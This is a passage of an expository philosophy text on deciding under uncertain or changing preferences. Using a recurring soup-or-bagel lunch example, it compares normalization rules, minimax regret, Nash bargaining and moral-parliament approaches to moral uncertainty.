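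Pettigrew's own solution is to compare a change in value over time with a difference in value at one time. Suppose Aneri judges that the value police work would gain for her equals the difference in value between two outcomes that are 7 apart on her present scale, and that the value conservation would lose equals the difference between two outcomes that are 4 apart. Her later utilities are then 3 + 7 = 10 for police work and 5 − 4 = 1 for conservation. These two values fix both the scale and the zero point of her later utilities.

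This is the right kind of information, and Pettigrew argues that Aneri can make such judgements without sensing how strong each desire is in absolute terms. But she still has to compare different selves. A serving officer could do this by remembering what she used to want, but Aneri has to do it before she joins. If she can't imagine her future values well enough to use extended preferences, it is not clear that she can judge how much her values will have changed.

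Another objection, which Pettigrew attributes to Hild, is that the answer can depend on how much detail we include. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to adopt Sophie, a child who is equally likely to be an introvert or an extrovert. If she adopts Sophie, then in five years the woman will still be unsure which type Sophie is, but living with her will have led the woman to prefer that type without noticing why. She will assign it a utility of 6 and the other type −2.

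At that point, her estimate of the value of being Sophie's parent will be the average, 2. But Sophie will be the type she values at 6. If we describe the outcome just as "adopting Sophie", her future self contributes 2, and if we include Sophie's personality, that self contributes 6. An alternative that every self values at 4 could therefore be better or worse than adopting, depending on the description. Pettigrew replies that we should include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about, which gives 6 here. That makes the answer stable, but a person facing a transformative choice may not know what her future selves would care about.

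### Preferences that are easy to satisfy

If the aim is to satisfy preferences, a person can do well by acquiring ones that are easy to satisfy. Suppose a hypnotist offers to make the woman crave stale bread whatever state her mouth is in, and stale bread is always available. If utility in every preference state runs from 0 to 1 with no further adjustment, accepting guarantees her 1, while her best order without hypnosis averages only 0.7. On these assumptions she should accept, even if the idea appals her.

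She can use the combined utility function without accepting this conclusion. Agreement requires only that, if she craves stale bread, getting it is better than not getting it. How good it is to crave stale bread and get it depends on the zero point for that state, which she can set low.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* gives a more serious version, in which a pill would replace a man's attachments, judgements and moral intuitions. By assumption, he would then be better off on every general measure of subjective well-being, including the satisfaction of his preferences. His new beliefs about his relationships and his effects on the world would also be accurate. Anyone who thinks he loses something by taking the pill must therefore think that his present attachments matter in some way that new ones cannot make up for.

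Averaging over selves weakens the reason to accept such offers but doesn't remove it. If Aneri's later self would assign police work a utility of 100 instead of 10, she should join the police unless her present self has about 98% of the weight. Pettigrew lets the weights differ between possible lives, so she could give less weight to a self whose values are very different from her own. But if she gives such selves no weight, she also ignores the preferences of the person who will have to live with her decision.

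Approval after the fact is a poor guide for similar reasons. In Pettigrew's example, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around forty, but waiting three months would avoid that risk. If she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not swap him for any other. Her later gladness seems a weak reason not to wait, partly because the child's own interests matter too. In work on nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option, Pettigrew discusses a related worry raised by Cass Sunstein and Paul that people may endorse a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values.

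### When a choice is only a sign

An act can also be evidence about a person's preferences without changing them. Suppose a sore mouth makes the woman more likely to choose soup, even before she notices any pain. She orders soup on 80% of the days when her mouth is sore and on 20% of other days. If her chance of soreness is 0.3 before she orders, it is about 0.63 given that she orders soup and about 0.10 given that she orders a bagel, even though her order has no effect on her mouth.

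With a scale of 3 and a zero point of −5, she should order soup, which has an expected utility of −0.6, compared with −0.8 for the bagel. If she instead uses the chance of soreness given each order, soup gets about −1.26 and the bagel about 0.42. The zero point, which should have cancelled, now makes her order the bagel. She risks a painful lunch because ordering the bagel is evidence against soreness.

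Causal decision theory avoids this by using the probability each state would have if she performed the act, counting only the act's effects. Unlike rinsing, ordering a bagel does not lower the chance of soreness. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each state given that she performs the act. Its defenders can reply that she usually notices the pull towards soup before she orders. She should then raise her estimate of the chance of soreness to 0.63 for both dishes, which gives soup −1.26 and the bagel about −2.79. Once she has taken the pull into account, her order is no further evidence of soreness, and both theories recommend soup. This reply depends on her noticing the pull, which people may not always do.

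The same reasoning applies when she is unsure of a lasting preference. If she finds herself volunteering to look after her friends' children, she may learn that she wants a child more than she thought. She should use that evidence when she compares having a child with not having one, but she should not count it again in favour of having a child on the grounds that people who choose to become parents tend to enjoy parenthood.

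Choices like having a child can both reveal preferences and change them, which makes other people's experience hard to use as evidence. Suppose 80 out of 100 parents who chose to have children say they are glad they did. Parenthood may have led most of them to value it, or most of them may have valued it already. Someone who has little wish for a child now should take much more encouragement from the figure in the first case than in the second.

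## Deciding without a common scale

The woman at lunch may have no anchor outcome she trusts and no reason to prefer one normalization rule to another, but she still has to order. Suppose her chance of soreness is 0.3, her order does not affect it, and she can say only that her scale for being sore lies between 1 and 4. That range includes 2.33, the threshold for ordering soup. Several rules would let her choose without picking a number from the range.

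### Following the most probable state

She could act on the preferences she is most likely to have, just as people following My Favourite Theory act on the moral view they think is most likely to be true. She would then order the bagel, no matter how much is at stake if her mouth is sore.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory in 2014. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) restates their answer to the objection that the rule ignores stakes. Suppose the slightly more probable of two theories values one act at 5 and another at 4, while its rival values them at 1 and 4. Critics argue that the rival's gap of 3 should outweigh the favourite's gap of 1. But if the theories have no common unit, the two gaps cannot be compared, so the objection assumes what is in dispute. Gustafsson and Torpman also argued that the rule never leads people into circular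 choices unless their favourite theory already does.

This is a good defence for someone who knows nothing about the scale. But if the woman learned that her scale was at least 3, she would have a good reason to order soup, and the rule would still recommend the bagel.

The rule also depends on how finely we divide the states. Suppose we split being well into "well and cheerful", "well and tired" and "well and busy", with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2. Soreness, at 0.3, is now the most probable state, so she orders soup, even though the chance that she will want the bagel is still 0.7. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe the same problem for moral theories. Someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism and 10% confident in ethical egoism may divide the 90% equally among ten versions of utilitarianism. Each version then has only 9%,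 so My Favourite Theory requires this person to act as an egoist.

Gustafsson and Torpman responded by counting two theories as one if the person is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. This merges the three kinds of good day if her tastes are the same on all of them. But if she wants jam on her bagel only when she is cheerful, the cheerful days stay separate. The other good days then have a combined probability of 0.45, so she still orders the bagel. A few more small differences in taste, however, would make her order the soup again.

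The philosopher William MacAskill raised this difficulty with the example of someone who is almost certain that benefits to the worse off matter more, but unsure exactly how much more. Each precise version of her view may be less probable than utilitarianism, even though she nearly rules utilitarianism out. Gustafsson replies that if the versions clearly belong together, some principle must group them, and the rule can use that principle.

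Choosing the dish most likely to be right avoids the problem, because the bagel has a 0.7 chance of being right however we divide the good days. But this rule also ignores stakes, and when each menu has two dishes, it produces the same circle among soup, toast and the bagel as the narrow normalization rules do.

### Accepting only what every scale supports

A more cautious rule is to choose a dish only if it has the highest expected utility at every scale from 1 to 4. Over this range, soup's expected utility runs from 0.3 to 1.2 while the bagel's stays at 0.7, so the rule does not settle the choice. With only these two dishes, it would select the bagel if the chance of soreness were below 0.2 and soup if it were above 0.5.

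Adding yoghurt, worth 0.3 when she is well and 0.8 when she is sore, doesn't settle the choice, because the bagel is best at scales below about 2.04, yoghurt between 2.04 and 3.5, and soup above 3.5. The rule can still eliminate some dishes. A salad worth 0.2 when she is well and 0.3 when she is sore would be better than the bagel on a sore day, but its expected utility is at most 0.5 in this range, so the bagel has higher expected utility at every scale in the range.

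If she has no view about which scale in the range is right, her preferences between soup and the bagel are incomplete, which is different from being indifferent. If she were indifferent, a free mint with the soup would be enough to make her order it. With incomplete preferences, she may still find soup with a mint neither better nor worse than the bagel.

Incomplete preferences can leave her worse off after a series of choices. Suppose she has soup with a mint. She swaps it for a bagel, which is no worse, and then swaps the bagel for plain soup, which is no worse than the bagel. She has now lost the mint and gained nothing in return. She could refuse any swap that leaves her with something worse than a dish she has already given up, but then her choices would depend on dishes she can no longer have.

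Economists have studied imprecise tastes since at least the 1960s, and some of their models allow incomplete preferences. In Hill's model of state-dependent utility, preferences are complete because a person evaluates outcomes pessimistically. Each state has its own set of utility functions, and she values an outcome in that state at the lowest utility any of those functions gives it. She then averages these values over the states. If her probabilities are also imprecise, she uses the least favourable ones.

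Because Hill gives the best and worst acts the same precise utility in every state, only outcomes in between can have imprecise utilities. Suppose the worst outcome is going without lunch and the best is winning a concert ticket, with utilities of 0 and 1 in both states. When she is well, soup is worth 0.2 and the bagel 0.3. When she is sore, the gap between them is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, which gives a scale between 1 and 4. Her order depends on which dish she is unsure about:

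| When sore, she is unsure about | Soup when sore | Bagel when sore | Value of ordering soup | Value of ordering the bagel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| how good soup is | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| how bad the bagel is | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The range of scales is the same in both rows, but she orders the bagel in the first and soup in the second, because she assumes the worst about whichever dish she is unsure of. Such caution may be reasonable in the cases Hill has in mind, such as health insurance, where people may struggle to judge outcomes in a state of health they have never experienced. But the model determines which dish she orders only because she has two anchor outcomes, which many people without a common scale lack.

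### Keeping the largest regret small

At any given scale, an order's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best order's. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Soup has a regret of 0.4 if her scale is 1, and the bagel has a regret of 0.5 if her scale is 4. Soup's largest regret is smaller, so she orders soup.

These regrets are in "well" units, because we set the scale for being well at 1. We could equally set the scale for being sore at 1 and let the scale for being well vary between 1 and 1/4.

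| | Regret if soreness does not change the scale | Regret if soreness makes it four times as large | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, in "well" units | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Bagel, in "well" units | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Soup, in "sore" units | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Bagel, in "sore" units | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

If she measures regret in "sore" units, she orders the bagel. When the scale is 4, one "sore" unit is worth four "well" units, so a regret of 0.5 becomes 0.125. When the scale is 1, the units are equal and the regret stays at 0.4. As in the two-envelopes problem, she needs a unit that is worth the same under each hypothesis about the scale, even though minimax regret does not use probabilities for the scales. If she is unsure only about sore days, she should use "well" units and order soup.

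She might try to avoid choosing a unit by measuring each order's expected utility as a share of the best order's, but these shares depend on where each utility function's zero is set. At worst, soup gives her 43% and the bagel 58%, so she orders the bagel. If we add 10 to both numbers in the well function, soup gives her at least 94.8% and the bagel at least 93.9%, so she orders soup.

Adding an option that she does not choose can also change her choice. Suppose the restaurant adds a chilli worth 2 when she is well and −1.5 when she is sore. At a scale of 1, the chilli has the highest expected utility, 0.95, which raises soup's largest regret in "well" units to 0.65. The bagel's largest regret is still 0.5 and the chilli's is 1.6, so she switches from soup to the bagel.

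Minimax regret is more useful for choosing questions. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) presents procedures for programs that have only partial information about a user's utility function. The procedures are designed to reduce the largest possible regret with as few questions as possible, and the user answers by comparing outcomes with gambles. Wang and Boutilier showed that a program can efficiently find the best next question under several definitions of "best". One definition worked considerably better than the others in their tests, and they proved guarantees about the improvement it brings.

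In the lunch example, a single question can make the choice of unit unimportant. A program could ask the woman to imagine that she is equally likely to be sore or well, and whether she would then give up the right lunch when well for a 40% chance of the right lunch when sore. She should say yes if her scale is above 2.5. If she says yes, soup is better at every remaining scale. If she says no, the bagel has the smaller maximum regret in either unit, at 0.05 in "well" units and 0.02 in "sore" units, compared with 0.4 in both for soup.

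### Bargaining between preference states

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way for people to divide the gains from an agreement without comparing their utilities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply a version of it to moral theories, with each theory's influence depending on its probability. At lunch, the bargaining parties are her two sets of preferences, and she chooses the order A with the largest value of

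[u_well(A) − d_well]^0.7 × [u_sore(A) − d_sore]^0.3.

The exponents are the probabilities of the states. d_well and d_sore are the disagreement point, the utilities that would result if the parties failed to agree. Options worse than this for either party are excluded.

The scales have no effect on the result. If we multiply the sore-mouth function by ten, the difference in the second bracket becomes ten times as large for every order, so every product is multiplied by 10^0.3, or about 2, and the ranking stays the same. A constant added to either function cancels in the subtraction. The method also avoids the problem of splitting, because dividing the good days into several states with the same preferences leaves the product unchanged.

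Suppose the disagreement point is the worst dish in each state, so both *d*s are 0. Soup and the bagel each have a product of 0, because each is the worst dish in one state. A lottery between them has a positive product, which is largest, at about 0.54, when the chance of the bagel is 0.7. She should therefore pick her lunch at random, giving each dish the same chance as the state in which it is better. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the chances always match the probabilities in this way when two theories disagree about two options and the disagreement point is the worst option for each theory, so the stakes make no difference in such cases.

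With more options, the method often favours compromises. If yoghurt were worth 0.7 in both states, she would order it for certain whenever the chance of soreness was between 0.3 and 0.7.

Maximizing the product violates Independence, because soup and the bagel tie at 0 but a lottery between them scores higher than either. It is equivalent to maximizing the probability-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains over the disagreement point. Logarithms rise more slowly as gains get larger, so the method avoids leaving either set of preferences with very little.

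This can look attractively cautious. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a donor who is unsure whether to fund work on poverty or on animal welfare and wants to split the money. If each theory's value rises in proportion to the money its cause receives, the method can support the split, whereas under averaging, giving everything to one of the causes is always at least as good. But the method rates the split no higher than tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be as happy with the coin.

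The disagreement point is harder to justify, since preference states don't really negotiate and nothing in particular would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates, including the worst available result for each theory, doing nothing, and picking a theory at random according to its probability and following it. The choice matters at lunch:

| Disagreement point | When well | When sore | What she orders |
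|---|---|---|---|
| Worst dish in each state | 0 | 0 | 0.7 chance of the bagel, otherwise soup |
| No lunch, equally bad in both states | −1 | −1 | bagel |
| No lunch, much worse when well | −3 | −0.2 | soup |

In bargaining between people, someone with more to lose if talks fail has a weaker position. In the last row, she orders soup because, by her preferences when well, she has more to lose from missing lunch. But hating to miss lunch when she is well is no reason to order a lunch that doesn't suit her then.

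A dish that nobody wants can also move the disagreement point. If the restaurant added the very hot curry, worth 0 when she is well and −9 when she is sore, the worst result when sore would become −9, and she would order the bagel for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by ignoring any option that is worse than another option on at least one theory and better on none.

They also show that the result can depend on whether someone makes decisions separately or together. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give money either to homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is equally unsure between two moral views:

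| | Utilitarian view | Common-sense view |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If she treats these as two decisions, she should toss a fair coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 on both views. If she treats them as one, she should let two die and fund extinction work, which is worth 9 on both views. To get the better result, she has to know which decisions to combine. Someone who averages utilities with a fixed scale doesn't have this problem when each view values the two decisions independently.

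Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to averaging with a suitable normalization rule. In the published version of their paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they say it is an open question which approach is better.

### Giving preferences delegates

Bostrom (2009) sketched a related idea, in which moral theories send delegates to an imaginary parliament, and Newberry and Ord develop it in more detail. Each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and they can negotiate before they vote. The delegates believe each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to make deals with a minority. But the option with the most votes wins, which prevents an option with very little support from being chosen by luck.

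In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare matters, which favours the pie. She gives 30% to a view that counts pigs but not clams, which favours the linguine, and 10% to one that counts all animals, which favours the curry. The other 20% goes to a view that forbids pork but permits the other two dishes. My Favourite Theory recommends the pie, while the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

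At lunch, 70 delegates would represent her preferences when well and 30 her preferences when sore. With only soup and the bagel on the menu, they have nothing to trade, and the bagel wins by 70 votes to 30. Adding yoghurt, with its usual utilities of 0.3 when well and 0.8 when sore, makes a deal possible. Under the lottery, the expected utilities without a deal are 0.7 for the "well" delegates and 0.3 for the "sore" ones. If 60 delegates vote for the bagel and 40 for yoghurt, these rise to 0.72 and 0.32, so both groups gain. But the final count replaces the lottery and selects the option with the most votes, so the bagel wins and the "sore" delegates get nothing for their concession.

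When the parliament compares options two at a time, it can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Newberry and Ord acknowledge this and say that bundling decisions together reduces the problem. But in practice, nobody could consult a parliament that settled every decision in a person's life at once.

They also point out that other rules for moral uncertainty resemble voting systems. Averaging utilities corresponds to a system in which each delegate scores every option and the highest total wins. The rules about what scores delegates may give then determine the scales.

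Kaczmarek and colleagues start from the simpler idea of dividing resources among moral views in proportion to their probabilities, which they say some philanthropists already seem to do. This is impossible when the options cannot be divided, and can be wasteful even when they can. In one of their examples, Jane is equally unsure whether creating happy people is good or whether it is wrong to create people at all. If she gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the effects cancel out. On both views, buying malaria nets would be better than achieving nothing, so the researchers argue that she should buy the nets, as representatives of the two views would if they could make a deal.

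### Plans that are worse in every state

Gustafsson no longer defends My Favourite Theory. His new objection does not compare utilities between theories, and it applies to many other rules that avoid a common scale. To restate it with food, suppose the woman is equally likely to be well or sore. In each state, her favourite dish is worth 5, yoghurt is worth 4 and the remaining dish is worth 1. Before she orders, she will check for a twinge in her gums, which she is equally likely to feel or not. If she feels one, her chance of being sore rises to 0.6, and she will have to choose between soup and yoghurt. If she doesn't, her chance of being sore falls to 0.4, and she will have to choose between the bagel and yoghurt.

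If she follows the most probable state, she orders the bagel without a twinge and soup with one. Suppose she is in fact well. She then has a 0.6 chance of feeling no twinge and getting a bagel worth 5, and a 0.4 chance of getting soup worth 1, for an average of 3.4. If she is sore, the average is also 3.4. Ordering yoghurt every time would give her 4 in either state, so the rule leads her to follow a plan that is worse whether she is well or sore. (It may seem odd that her options depend on the twinge, but Gustafsson has a longer example without this feature.)

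Rules that equalize ranges or variances over the dishes available at each choice give the same plan. The Nash method does only slightly better if she applies it to each choice separately, with the worst available dish in each state as the disagreement point. She then has a 0.4 chance of yoghurt each time, which averages 3.64 in both states.

She could avoid the bad plan by deciding what to order in each case before she checks for a twinge, and then sticking to her decision. Gustafsson objects that her order would then depend on dishes she can no longer choose. He also sees no reason why her judgement before the check should have special authority afterwards.

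A fixed scale avoids the bad plan without this difficulty. Averaging favours the bagel when the woman feels no twinge only if her scale is below 0.5, and soup when she feels one only if her scale is above 2. No single scale meets both conditions, so she avoids the bad plan as long as she keeps the same scale throughout. If she used 0.4 when she felt no twinge and 3 when she felt one, she would be back to the plan that is worse in both states. Gustafsson thinks any particular exchange rate between moral theories is arbitrary, but concludes that averaging may still be the best approach for someone who is morally uncertain.
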